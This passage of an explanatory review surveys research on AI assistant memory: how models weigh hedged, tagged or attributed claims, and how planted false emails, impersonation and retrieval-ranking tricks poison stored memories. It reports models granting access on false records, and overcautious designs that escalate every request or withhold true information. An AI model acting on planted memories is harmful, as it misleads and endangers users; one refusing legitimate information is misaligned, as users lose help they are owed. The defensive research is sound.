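| Removing the brackets | +6.7 | +12.8 |
| Using full sentences | +12.5 | +0.6 |
| Giving each part its own line, without brackets | +6.1 | +2.5 |
| Adding irrelevant text | +0.8 | −10.3 |

Labels helped on both models, but making the note longer didn't help on either. Full sentences mattered a lot on Haiku but hardly at all on Sonnet, so a developer can't assume that the best format for one model will suit another. Kwon rescored the results with FACTWASH and confirmed the overall advantage of the labelled form, but found almost no effect from the labels themselves. That may be because FACTWASH's word lists don't cover entries such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". The evidence for the labels therefore depends on the model's judgments.

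A note in plain sentences, such as "Alice owes $900. This came from an unknown biller. It is unverified", did about as well as the labelled form. Labelled fields have the added advantage that ordinary code can check whether they are present. Kwon's checker rejects a record if the source text names a speaker but the record's source field is empty, or if the source text contains a recognized hedge but the record marks the claim as certain. The checker can't tell whether the name in the field is correct.

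The labelled form did worst when sources disagreed. One note listed the Helsinki office as responsible for a client, and its source field read "sales said Helsinki, the account plan says Berlin". Both attributions had to fit into one field, where they were as easy to cut as an aside. Across seven claims of this kind, the labels gave Sonnet essentially no advantage. Kwon suggests allowing more than one source but hasn't tested it. Storing each person's claim as its own record might also work. If the clinic told Alice that it had never billed her, the store would then have separate records of the biller's claim and the clinic's.

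One author invented all 120 claims, and both models come from Anthropic and are no longer its newest. A model did most of the judging. Kwon checked 50 of the judgments by hand and agreed with 86%, but that check wasn't independent either. In a real system, a model would also have to fill in the fields. Kwon tried this with only ten notes, and the model completed every field. The number of final records with no detected loss rose from three to seven.

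In these experiments, the text that the model compressed included the source, so the model could always cut it. Ordinary code can prevent this for the sender's name by attaching it to the finished record, but the model can still cut a source mentioned only in the message, such as Alice's accountant.

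## How models respond to doubts and labels attached to a claim

Storing a claim's source, or doubts about the claim, only helps if the model that later reads the record takes them into account. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon tested whether models do this, separately from storage, by putting finished records directly into a model's prompt and checking what it decided.

### Seven wordings of one false record

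The model acted as an access-control agent, deciding whether people may open company resources. Clearance had four levels: viewer, editor, admin and owner. The agent could grant a request, deny it, or escalate it if it couldn't reliably determine the person's clearance. In this test, Alice was only a viewer, but the agent's only information about her was a record describing her as an admin. Kwon wrote this record in seven ways and tried each on five models, with 72 requests per model. The table gives the share of requests that the agent wrongly granted.

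| Wording of the record | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, but "a user states" it | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, falsely credited to the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
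| "Rumor has it Alice is an admin" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "A user thinks" she is an admin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The design of the test determines the 81% figure. Kwon's program generated requests at various levels, and in 81% of them Alice asked for something that an admin may open but a viewer may not. An agent that treats the record as true grants exactly those requests, whichever model it runs on. When Kwon instead had three of the models handle every level in turn, the same behaviour gave 67%, because an admin may open two of the three levels above viewer. A figure of 81% therefore means that the agent acted on the record every time it could. The lower figures are more informative, because the identical ones are not independent measurements of how readily each model accepts the record.

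Doubtful wording usually stopped the agent from granting access, but naming a source mostly didn't. Attributing the record to a user clearly lowered the rate of granting access only on Haiku 4.5. Kwon concludes that the agents respond to how confident a record sounds, not to where it came from.

The second half of that conclusion goes too far. "A user" isn't an obviously bad source, and nothing in the prompt shows that the official label is false, so sensible weighing of sources could produce the same results. When Kwon tested an anonymous source on three of the models, "someone said" cut wrong grants from 85% to between 35% and 45%. The models did discount the anonymous source, but not enough to make the agent safe. Storing a memory as "An unknown biller claims that Alice owes $900" is therefore not enough on its own, and the draft still needs to be checked.

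A general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the results either. Kwon reversed the test by making Alice an admin but recording her as a viewer. Three models then denied every legitimate request when the record was worded confidently. When it included "probably" or "rumor has it", Sonnet and Llama stopped doing this, but GPT-4o mini did not.

"Reportedly" was one of the weakest signs of doubt. On four of the five models, the agent granted as many requests when the claim was worded "Alice is reportedly an admin" as when it was stated plainly, and on Llama the rate was 68%. Other hearsay phrases had unpredictable effects. "I heard" reduced wrong grants to zero on Sonnet but had no effect on Llama, and "sources say" had no effect on any of the three models tested. More capable models did better, but not consistently. Averaged over "rumor has it", "someone said" and "reportedly", GPT-5.4 wrongly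 granted 5% of requests and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini granted 41%.

Kwon also read the reasons that three of the agents gave for granting access when the claim was hedged with "reportedly". GPT-4o mini and Llama each granted access 19 times without mentioning the doubt, while Sonnet mentioned it in 18 of its 19 grants. These counts come from a keyword search, and a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its decision. Still, Sonnet's answers suggest that a model can detect a doubt and act on the claim anyway.

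### Tags and instructions

In the tests above, the doubt was part of the sentence. Kwon also tried adding a warning to the unchanged confident statement. A passive tag marks the record as unverified. A distrust instruction tells the agent that the record is unreliable and that it should escalate any decision that depends on it.

Kwon tested both on false records, using a new set of requests. An agent that believed the records would wrongly grant 77% of these requests. Kwon then repeated the test with correct records, which gave the agent everything it needed to decide, so any escalation was unnecessary.

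| Model | False record, with tag: wrongly granted | False record, with instruction: wrongly granted | Correct record, with tag: escalated | Correct record, with instruction: escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 0% | 42% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 0% | 74% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% | 0% | 19% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 0% | 14% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

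The tag did not reduce wrong grants on GPT-4o mini or Qwen. It did reduce them on the two Claude models, but it also made them escalate many requests they should have granted or denied. The instruction eliminated wrong grants, but only because every model escalated every request (last column).

With the instruction, the agents treated false records the same as correct ones, and a rule that escalated everything would have scored just as well. A better model couldn't have done better, because the record was the only evidence and carried the same warning whether it was true or false. The agents decided correctly only when Kwon gave them a second source to check.

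A company might sensibly escalate every access request based on unverified records. Kwon acknowledges that the grants count as unauthorized only because of a rule written for the test. The drawback is more obvious for a personal assistant, which would also hold back the news about dinner if it were told to distrust all email.

Doubt expressed in the claim itself has a similar limit. "Alice is probably an admin" reads the same whether or not she is one, so the wording can only help if false records contain more doubt than true ones. To create that difference, Kwon told the model that writes memories to preserve any hedge or attribution in the original remark. For hedged hearsay, wrong grants fell from 45% to 10% and escalations rose from 35% to 70%. Memories based on confident, authoritative statements led to no wrong grants or escalations. The instruction helps only when people who are unsure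 sound unsure, so it wouldn't help with the biller's flat demand.

A tag can also be lost when a model does arithmetic. In another of Kwon's tests, the model had to add new amounts to an incorrect subtotal from memory. Tagging the subtotal as unverified made no difference, and every later total was wrong. An assistant adding up Alice's monthly bills could similarly include the $900 in a total without mentioning that the amount is in doubt.

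### Why "never verified" worked and the tag often failed

The words "recorded but never verified" almost eliminated wrong grants on all five models, while a tag with much the same meaning had no effect on two of them. Kwon's paper doesn't give the exact text of the tag in the access test, but it does for a second task, in which an agent approved expenses against a remaining budget. The budget figure in memory was too high, so an agent that trusted it would approve expenses the project couldn't afford.

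The tag in this task was a bracketed note after the figure. It said that the figure came from an earlier record, that the ledger entries behind it were gone, and that "this figure was never reconciled". A separate test compared different wordings, one of which described the budget as recorded but never reconciled. The table gives the share of wrong approvals before and after Kwon added each warning. The starting rates differ because the tests used different expense requests.

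| Model | Tag in brackets | Reworded record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% → 6% | 38% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% → 19% | 38% → 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66% → 34% | 38% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66% → 66% | 38% → 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 66% → 63% | 38% → 0% |

Both warnings contain "never reconciled", so that phrase can't explain why GPT-4o mini ignored one and heeded the other. Kwon's explanation is that a model can separate a label from the confident statement beside it and ignore the label. Rewording the record makes the doubt part of the claim. "Alice is recorded as admin" only describes what a record contains, whereas "Remaining project budget: $5,000 (never reconciled)" states an amount and then comments on it.

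This is probably right, but another of Kwon's results complicates it. Kwon also tested three sentences that said explicitly that nobody had checked the claim. Two of them put the doubt after a flat statement, as in "Alice is an admin, though this is unverified." On average, the three sentences cut wrong grants from 81% to 27% or less on every model. So a doubt that follows a claim can still work, at least when it is in the same sentence. Kwon didn't test the same words in both positions with the same requests, so the results don't settle the matter.

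The effect of a tag also varied between tests of the same model. When the false record came from Mem0, the tag cut Sonnet's wrong grants only from 72% to 52%, although it had worked well in the access test above. It cut GPT-4o mini's wrong grants from 72% to 32%, although it had had no effect on that model earlier. A developer can't assume a tag that works on one kind of record will work on another.

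These results favour recording the debt as "An unknown biller claims that Alice owes $900, and nobody has verified this" over "Alice owes $900 (unverified)". Kwon found separately that models also lose bracketed doubts more easily when they shorten a record.

### Advice that is no better than chance

Kwon's tests can't show how much a model should discount a doubtful record, because "probably" has no exact value. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, avoided this problem by telling models exactly how reliable a piece of advice was. The models answered multiple-choice questions with four options. Each prompt described a predictor that is right with a certain probability and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, and then gave the predictor's answer.

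Probability theory determines how much this advice should change the model's estimates. Suppose the model gives option D a 10% chance of being correct before seeing the advice, and the predictor, which is right 25% of the time, picks D.

- If D is correct, the probability that the predictor picks D is 25%.
- If another option is correct, the predictor is wrong 75% of the time and divides its wrong answers equally among three options, so the probability that it picks D is again 75% ÷ 3 = 25%.

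The predictor is equally likely to pick D whether or not D is correct, so its choice is no evidence either way, and the probability of D should stay at 10%. If the predictor were right half the time, it would pick D 50% of the time when D is correct and about 17% of the time when D is wrong, and the probability of D should rise to 25%. If it were right only 5% of the time, its choice would be evidence against D, and the probability should fall to about 2%.

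Guo and colleagues express the general rule in log-odds. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability that it is wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. If the predictor is right with probability r, the log-odds of the answer it picks should change by

log(3r / (1 − r))

At r = 25%, this is log(1), which is zero. The benchmark is the same for every question, whatever probability the model initially gave the answer. It assumes that the model accepts the description of the predictor.

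The researchers tested two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, on 200 questions each. They let the models reason before answering and ran each question 200 times at each stated accuracy. They chose which options to suggest without regard to whether the options were correct. The table compares the average change in log-odds with the benchmark.

| Stated accuracy | Benchmark | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
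|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Rule the answer out | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| 5% | −1.8 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| 25% | 0 | +1.6 | +2.7 |
| 50% | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.9 |
| 95% | +4.0 | +1.9 | +4.0 |
| 100% | Accept the answer | +2.1 | +4.4 |

Both models moved substantially towards advice that should not have affected their choices. When the advice had a stated accuracy of 25%, Qwen chose the suggested option in 85% of runs, up from 49%, and Gemma chose it in 72%, also up from 49%. In the worked example, a shift as large as Qwen's would raise option D from 10% to about 62%. The models also moved towards the advice of a predictor that was always wrong.

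The stated accuracy had too little effect on the models, especially Gemma. At 95%, Qwen's shift was almost exactly right and Gemma's was less than half as large as it should have been, so the models weren't simply too trusting.

Both models moved away from an option when the prompt explicitly advised against it, for example by saying that a professor thinks the answer is not D. They did much worse when they had to work out that a source was unreliable. Even when the prompt attributed the suggestion to a malicious actor trying to mislead them, both moved slightly towards it on average, by about 0.4. They rejected the suggestion because of its source in some runs but took it as an order in others. Qwen wrote "It is an instruction to me" in its reasoning in one of the runs where it took the suggestion as an order.

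Guo and colleagues also placed a suggestion inside a mock web page and warned the models that the excerpt was untrusted and that they shouldn't rely on its answer. This is the closest of their tests to an assistant reading a stranger's email. For a professor's suggestion, the warning removed only about half of the effect, reducing Qwen's shift from 3.7 to 1.7.

They suggest that training may cause some of this. They rewarded a small artificial model equally for following hints from an informative source and from an uninformative one. The model learned to follow both, though it followed the informative source more. This shows that such training can produce the pattern, but not that it did so in Qwen or Gemma. The main experiments also covered only models with two to four billion parameters, far smaller than those behind leading assistants.

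### Larger and newer models

In tests, some larger models use a source's stated reliability much better. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, first asked four models multiple-choice questions without advice. They then added a sentence saying that a source had chosen a particular wrong option. The table shows how often a model that had answered correctly switched to that option.

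| Model | Source right 20% of the time | Right 50% | Right 90% | "A subject expert" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 2% | 20% | 37% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1% | 9% | 59% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 7% | 10% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 28% | 26% | 37% |

Gemma 4 31B responded strongly to the source's stated accuracy, unlike the much smaller Gemma in the previous study. Qwen3-32B gave up correct answers about as often for a source described as usually wrong as for one described as nearly always right. Switching can be reasonable, since an expert's opinion is evidence and the model couldn't know that the researchers had made it up. The lowest switching rates may be noise, because Ravikiran and Vohra didn't report how often models switch to the same option without advice. They turned off extended reasoning where they could, so the results may not apply to models that use it.

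Newer models also take a source's reliability into account. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief that the model would otherwise reject. All four models followed a false claim more often when the prompt gave its source a better record. When the user and a more trustworthy source suggested different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's answer.

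But the models that resisted bad claims also tended to resist good ones. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion only 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. When the same suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%. The suggestion was correct in half the questions, so Opus 5 was rejecting useful corrections. Prompts that warned models against deferring to the user made them adopt fewer suggestions, both correct and incorrect. This is a milder version of the problem with Kwon's distrust instruction, which led agents to refuse true records as well as false ones.

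A model may also correctly identify the more reliable source but not use that information when choosing between claims. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources disagreed and one had been right more often in the past. They asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate prompt, which claim the model supported. Then they swapped the two records and measured how much the model's choices changed. A change of 100 percentage points means the model always followed the source with the better record, and zero means the swap made no difference.

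| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

Asking a model whether it understands a label is therefore a poor test of whether the label works. But a model with a low figure may still respond to other evidence about sources. GPT-5.4 responded strongly to whether reports came from independent observations, while GPT-6 Sol hardly responded to that.

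Zhang and colleagues then gave some models an explicit principle for weighing evidence. In two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, this increased the effect of source records by 39 and 47 points. Both models still answered every question correctly when a trusted record settled it. Such an instruction can therefore change a model's choices without making it refuse to decide, at least in models of that size. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model didn't show a comparable change.

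Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, ran the test closest to plain hearsay, using some of the latest models. The models gave the probability of a statement before and after they received one new piece of information. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The prompt introduced the new information either as something "you learned" or with "Someone said that". The table shows the average change in probability in the expected direction, in percentage points.

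| Model | "You learned" | "Someone said that" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 19.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | 28.3 | 24.2 |

Information attributed to an anonymous report moved models' probability estimates about 80 to 86% as much as information presented as known. Part of the reduction came from models moving in the wrong direction more often, not just moving less. GPT-6.1 Sol moved the wrong way 9% of the time when information was presented as known and 12% when it was reported. Jhang doesn't say that this discount is too small, because the data show only which way a probability should move, not how far. The discount may be reasonable for everyday remarks, since people who mention a festival are usually right. It would be far too small for an unexpected bill from a stranger, but Jhang didn't test whether models discount such claims more.

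These experiments also limited the models to choosing an option, giving a probability or making a decision, so none could write "A biller emailed you asking for $900, but I have no other record of it." A model that gives a doubtful claim too much weight when it has to pick an answer might still attribute the claim properly in conversation. Conversely, Sonnet 4.6 explained that Alice's clearance was unverified and then granted her access.

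## Tests of separated memory, and the useful information it holds back

Some tests let the model answer in its own words, as a real assistant would. Spencer used one to compare several memory designs on the same invented inboxes.

Most memory tests begin with conversations and derive the right answers from them, which introduces errors. Spencer started with the facts instead. A program wrote a script of facts about each fictional user, including when each fact was true and which channel it would arrive by. A language model then turned the script into chats and emails, and a checker confirmed that every scripted fact appeared in the text. The questions also came from the script, so the right answers were fixed before the chats and emails were written.

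The script kept the user's sent mail separate from received mail, because someone else wrote the received mail. Spencer planted false messages among the ordinary received ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions for every memory design, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers.

### Six emails of rising plausibility

In one experiment, Spencer planted six false emails: an absurd lottery win, a generic debt, a subscription charge, an invoice that fitted the user's circumstances, a message impersonating someone the user knew, and an instruction aimed at the memory. The assistant asserted three of the six when it used a flat store, and none when it used the graph that stores third parties' statements as claims.

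The three failures were the subscription, the invoice and the impersonation. The lottery win was probably too absurd to work, and the instruction too openly manipulative. The generic debt, which most resembles the email Alice received, also didn't work on the flat store. A biller who mentioned a clinic she had visited might have done better. A test with only crude scams would have missed these failures.

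The assistant asserted a stored claim even though it was flagged "unconfirmed". This fits Kwon's finding that models often ignore a tag attached to a confident statement.

### What zero failures in 14 can prove

Spencer also planted one false claim for each of 14 users and asked about each claim three times. The table shows how many of these claims the assistant asserted at least once, and each design's accuracy on the full set of questions.

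| Design | What the model reads | False claims asserted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | Links relevant to the question, with third-party statements stored as claims | 0 of 14 | 93.2% |
| Full transcript | Every message in order | 0 of 14 | 97.9% |
| Curated map | A short overview that a model rewrites to fit a length limit | 2 of 14 | 94.2% |
| Layered design | An overview compiled from the graph and event records, plus relevant links | 2 of 14 | 96.8% |

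The layered design, which Spencer developed into Veracium, was the most accurate of the memory systems. However, its overview is flat text, and it let through false claims that the graph alone had blocked.

A score of zero in 14 doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If the assistant asserts a planted claim with probability p, and the claims are independent of each other, it gets through all 14 without a failure with probability (1 − p)¹⁴. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

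(1 − p)¹⁴ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/14) ≈ 1 − 0.807 ≈ 0.19

The graph could therefore fail on almost one in five false emails and still have a reasonable chance of producing this result. The same calculation for the six emails in the first experiment gives an upper limit of 39% on the failure rate.

Counting all 42 answers would wrongly lower the limit to about 7%, because asking the same question three times shows how much the model's answers vary, not how the memory would handle a different email. Spencer acknowledges that even 19% is optimistic because the 14 claims came from similar templates. To get the limit below 5%, the graph would have to handle 59 different false emails without a failure.

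The difference between the designs is even less certain. A paired test counts only the claims on which two designs gave different results. The graph and the curated map differed on two claims, and the graph did better on both. If the designs were equally good, two differences would still favour the same design half the time. Six differences in the same direction would have met the usual standard of evidence, since that happens by chance only about 3% of the time.

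The results apply to ordinary scams and spam, which probably make up most of what Alice's assistant would receive. The tests included no planted emails from an attacker who studied the memory and adjusted the wording until something worked.

### Why the transcript also passed

A transcript is flat text, so the graph's structure can't be the only thing that prevents these failures. Spencer points out that the transcript still showed which messages were received mail, while the curated map lost that distinction when a model summarized them. On this reading, the model needs to see who wrote a claim, and a graph is one way to show it. The designs also differed in how they selected and formatted text, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

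A larger test supports this interpretation. In *SAFE-Mem*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a memory graph that links each claim to its source and restricts how the assistant may use claims from outside sources. They tested it on nearly 3,000 attempts to plant false memories through web pages, emails and other documents. An answer that only reported what the document said didn't count as a failure. With the restrictions on, GPT-4o mini endorsed or acted on 6.2% of the planted memories. When they kept the graph but removed the restrictions and source labels, and let in the original outside text, the figure rose to 62.3%. With an ordinary list of extracted facts instead of a graph, it was 49.8%. So neither a graph nor the original wording gave any protection by itself.

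Kwon's access-control tests seem to show the opposite, since most of those agents acted on a confident claim whatever its source. The task may explain part of the difference, because Kwon's agents had to grant, deny or escalate a request, whereas Spencer's assistant could just say that an email had arrived. The content also differed, and a colleague's promotion is more believable than a stranger's demand for money.

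The choice of model may matter most. Haiku 4.5 wrote all the answers in Spencer's tests. It was also the only one of Kwon's five models that clearly made fewer wrong decisions when the false claim was attributed to a user. Spencer may therefore have tested the graph with a model unusually likely to benefit from it. Spencer plans to add a second answering model.

Even Haiku 4.5 didn't always respond to original wording. When Kwon gave it messages stored word for word, it granted every request that the false claim would have allowed, while Sonnet 4.6 granted none. Adding an "unverified" tag to the original messages then cut Haiku's wrong grants from 72% to 6%. The same tag on Mem0's rewritten records cut them only to 46%. Original wording and a warning worked much better together than either did alone, although neither affected Qwen 2.5.

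Keeping a full transcript may be the simplest choice for a user with little history. In Spencer's test, it was at least as accurate as the best memory system over the shorter period. After nine weeks, the two judging models gave conflicting results on whether the transcript or the layered design was better, and using the transcript meant reading about twice as much text per question. The transcript grows with every message, so it would soon become impractical for a real inbox.

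### The leak through event records

The layered design stored third parties' statements as claims, but the false $890 renewal notice still reappeared in its answers. It came through a dated event record, and the assistant was allowed to mention events.

Spencer built the assertion gate in response. The paper describes the gate but doesn't evaluate it, and lists an evaluation as the first item of future work. The available evidence comes from the project's own checks. According to Veracium's introductory documentation, reproduced by Socket, the library passed all five parts of its acceptance test without asserting a planted claim. Spencer also replayed 200 public conversations with false claims inserted into 15% of the turns, and the checking software found no leaks. That software had access to the planted claims, and Spencer calls the exercise a smoke test, not evidence that the library is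 ready for real use.

Over the nine-week histories, the layered design got 132 of 972 answers wrong, and in 124 of those the assistant gave a specific wrong answer instead of saying that it didn't know. With the least accurate design, the assistant said it didn't know in about 37% of its errors, compared with 6% for the layered design. A high accuracy score therefore doesn't show that an assistant will be careful with claims it can't support.

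### True information that caution loses

Before testing any memory, Spencer gave a model all the messages and asked it every question the program had generated. It failed 5 of 220, each time because the only evidence was something a third party had written, such as a relative's email, and the model declined to state it as fact. This caution would protect Alice from the biller, but it would also make her miss dinner.

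Spencer removed the five questions because the test required answers that the messages could support. This is reasonable for comparing memory designs, but it also removed the questions on which a cautious design would have done worst. The accuracy figures above therefore understate how much accuracy is lost by distrusting third parties. We also can't estimate from 5 in 220 how often the problem would arise in practice, because Spencer's script determined how many facts arrived only by email. In a real inbox, most appointments, deliveries and changes of plan arrive only that way.

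Li and colleagues measured a much larger loss. They tested an existing defence that withheld every memory derived from outside content. On GPT-5.6-terra, it cut the success rate of planted memories from 26.7% to 2.7%. But it also cut how often the assistant could supply something users had explicitly asked it to remember, from 75.9% to 9.6%. People often make such requests in the same message as a document or web page, so the defence treated the user's own words as outside content too. For example, Alice might write "Remember that I don't eat gelatine, and summarize this menu", and the defence would withhold the fact about gelatine because it came in the same message as the menu.

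SAFE-Mem avoids this by recording the source of each sentence separately. It kept successful attacks at 2.6% and answered 86.3% of requests for remembered information. Much of the stricter defence's loss was therefore avoidable.

Caution about sources can even make an assistant less safe. In Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, models kept records of who was allowed to do what in a company, and other models acted on those records. The researchers told the record-keeping models to store only permissions that an authorized approver had granted. The table compares results with and without this instruction.

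| Task | Unauthorized requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | 26.6% → 8.5% | 96.2% → 98.5% |
| Finance | 45.9% → 11.8% | 98.8% → 99.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 10.5% → 20.4% | 88.4% → 78.7% |

The instruction worked well for purchases and trades but made both kinds of error more common in cybersecurity. This may be because a model looking only for new permissions can fail to record that someone has withdrawn an old one. Similarly, an assistant that ignored third-party mail could miss a clinic's notice that it had cancelled a charge on Alice's bill.

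### Choosing whether to assert, attribute or withhold

An assistant can state a third party's claim as fact, attribute it to whoever made it, or leave it out. *I-CALM* (2026), a paper on when language models should decline to answer, argues that confidence alone can't settle this kind of choice, because it also depends on how bad it would be to be wrong or to say nothing.

Let p be the probability that the claim is true. Asserting it costs L if it is false, and withholding it costs M if it is true. Attributing it costs c either way, which is the trouble Alice takes to check. The expected costs are:

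- assert: (1 − p) × L
- attribute: c
- withhold: p × M

The invented numbers below show how the sister's message differs from the bill, assuming that checking gives Alice the right answer.

| | Dinner has moved to Saturday | Alice owes $900 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is true | 97% | 20% |
| Cost of asserting it if false | $60 for a wasted evening | $900 paid to a stranger |
| Cost of withholding it if true | $60 for a missed dinner | $100 in late fees |
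| Cost of checking | $1 | $5 |
| **Expected cost: assert** | $1.80 | $720 |
| **Expected cost: attribute** | $1 | $5 |
| **Expected cost: withhold** | $58.20 | $20 |

Attribution is the cheapest option in both cases. Withholding the news about dinner would be the serious mistake there, while asserting it would cost only 80 cents more than attributing it. With the bill, the serious mistake would be to assert the claim.

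In general, attribution is best when

c / M < p < 1 − c / L

The assistant should attribute the claim about the dinner when its probability is between about 2% and 98%, and the claim about the bill when its probability is between 5% and 99.4%. These wide ranges help because models are poor at judging how reliable a source is. The assistant doesn't need to know whether the bill has a 20% or a 60% chance of being real, since it should attribute the claim in either case.

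Outside the range, asserting or withholding a claim is better than attributing it. If the sister's messages about dinner were right 99% of the time, asserting the news would have an expected cost of 60 cents, less than the dollar it costs to check. If only 1 in 100 such bills were real, withholding them, roughly as people do with obvious spam, would have an expected cost of a dollar, compared with $5 for attribution.

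The calculation favors attribution by assuming that Alice always checks. As the exchange about what she owes showed, she may hear "According to an email, $900" as an answer and pay. If a fraction q of people did that when the bill was false, attribution would cost 5 + 0.8 × 900 × q dollars. It would be cheaper than withholding only if q were below about 2%. Adding a sentence such as "I have no other record of this debt" could therefore change which option is better.

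Attribution also depends on the model, which may still state a marked claim as fact. Li and colleagues compared withholding unsuitable claims from the model with showing them under a label that limited their use.

| Model | Planted memories endorsed: withheld | Planted memories endorsed: labelled | Accuracy on LoCoMo: withheld | Accuracy on LoCoMo: labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 2.6% | 6.2% | 61.3% | 63.9% |
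| GPT-4o mini | 6.2% | 19.6% | 54.6% | 57.5% |

Labelling made the assistant slightly more useful on ordinary questions with both models. It also let through more than twice as many false claims with the stronger model and about three times as many with the weaker one. A developer using a weak model has more reason to withhold doubtful claims, or to check the draft before the user sees it.

SAFE-Mem first determines what kind of claim the user's question calls for. If Alice asks "What did that biller write?", a stranger's email is the right source, even if the debt is very unlikely. If she asks which bills to pay first, the email isn't an authoritative source. "What do I owe?" is harder, because SAFE-Mem would probably treat it as a request for a fact about Alice, which a stranger can't establish, and leave the email out. Given the costs above, Alice would be better off hearing about it.

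Finally, an attribution must name the right person. *MemArena* (2026), a test of personal assistants, checks this with questions such as "Who first told you about Alice's appointment, and when?" An assistant would do more harm by crediting the biller's claim to Alice's accountant than by saying nothing.

### Trusting some senders more than others

A designer might give each sender a trust score and let the assistant rely on the higher-scoring ones, since the sister is usually right and the biller is a stranger. Two studies show how hard it is to set trust scores for whole channels, such as web pages or the user's own messages.

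Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, examined a memory system that adds a trust bonus when it ranks records. In simplified form, its default settings were:

score = 0.60 × similarity + 0.15 × trust

Records from the user's own conversations had a trust value of 0.7, and those from untrusted channels had 0. This gave the user's records a bonus of 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105, which an untrusted record could overcome if its similarity to the question was higher by more than 0.105 ÷ 0.60 = 0.175. Karunanidhi planted false records that reused the wording of the questions, which gave them a similarity advantage of 0.32. The trust bonus made almost no difference. The false records reduced the assistant's accuracy from 85% to 31.7% with the bonus and 30% without it.

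Karunanidhi then raised the weight on trust to 0.35 and lowered the weight on similarity to 0.45. An untrusted record now needed an advantage of 0.54, and accuracy rose to 47.5%. But in a separate test with no false records, where the true information came from an untrusted channel, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%. None of the records containing the answer reached the model for any of the 120 questions, and it nearly always said it couldn't answer. With these settings, the email about Saturday would rank below Alice's older chats and not reach the model.

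Karunanidhi proposes limiting how much of the retrieved text can come from untrusted channels, instead of lowering that text's score, but hasn't tested this. Returning unverified claims in their own block could work similarly if the system reserved space for them. The system would also need a limit for each sender, or twenty reminders from a biller could fill the block and push out the sister's message.

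The memory system in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) gives each possible value of a fact a probability, which every new message raises or lowers. How much a message counts depends on the trust in its channel or how confident it sounds, whichever is lower. Confident wording therefore can't make a message count for more than its channel's trust allows. This matters because Singh's software gave confidently worded false claims an average reliability of 0.96.

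If only two values are possible and a message has a reliability of r, it multiplies the odds of the value it supports by

r / (1 − r)

At r = 0.5 this equals 1, so the message doesn't change the system's belief. At r = 0.2 it equals 0.25, so repeating a false claim lowers the system's belief in it. In Singh's simulation, 50 false messages at r = 0.2 never overturned a belief based on four trusted ones. Above 0.5, each repetition strengthens belief in the claim, and the protection failed once trust in the channel exceeded about 0.55.

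The same formula can also reduce belief in true messages. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a trust level of 0.3, the system's accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. If the dinner could only be on Friday or Saturday, the sister's email at this trust level would multiply the odds of Saturday by 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43, making the system less confident that dinner was on Saturday. A source that can't be verified should have little effect on a belief, but this rule treats it as usually wrong.

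A trusted tool can also deliver text written by a stranger. For this reason, *MemLineage* (2026), a design for tracking where memories come from, puts the output of audited tools in a middle category. A digital signature can prove that a calendar app delivered an invitation, but anyone may have written the invitation's text. In Singh's tests, false claims that passed through a trusted tool always succeeded unless the system traced them back to their original source.

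Impersonation defeats trust in individual senders more directly, because a forged message receives whatever trust the real sender has earned, so a fraudster gains more by impersonating a sender with a better record. Veracium's rule about payments doesn't help when the forged message only changes a plan. If the assistant trusted the sister enough to state her news as fact, it would repeat a forged email to Alice as "Dinner is on Friday" without naming the sister, and Alice wouldn't know whom to ask.

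## When a reported claim may be treated as established

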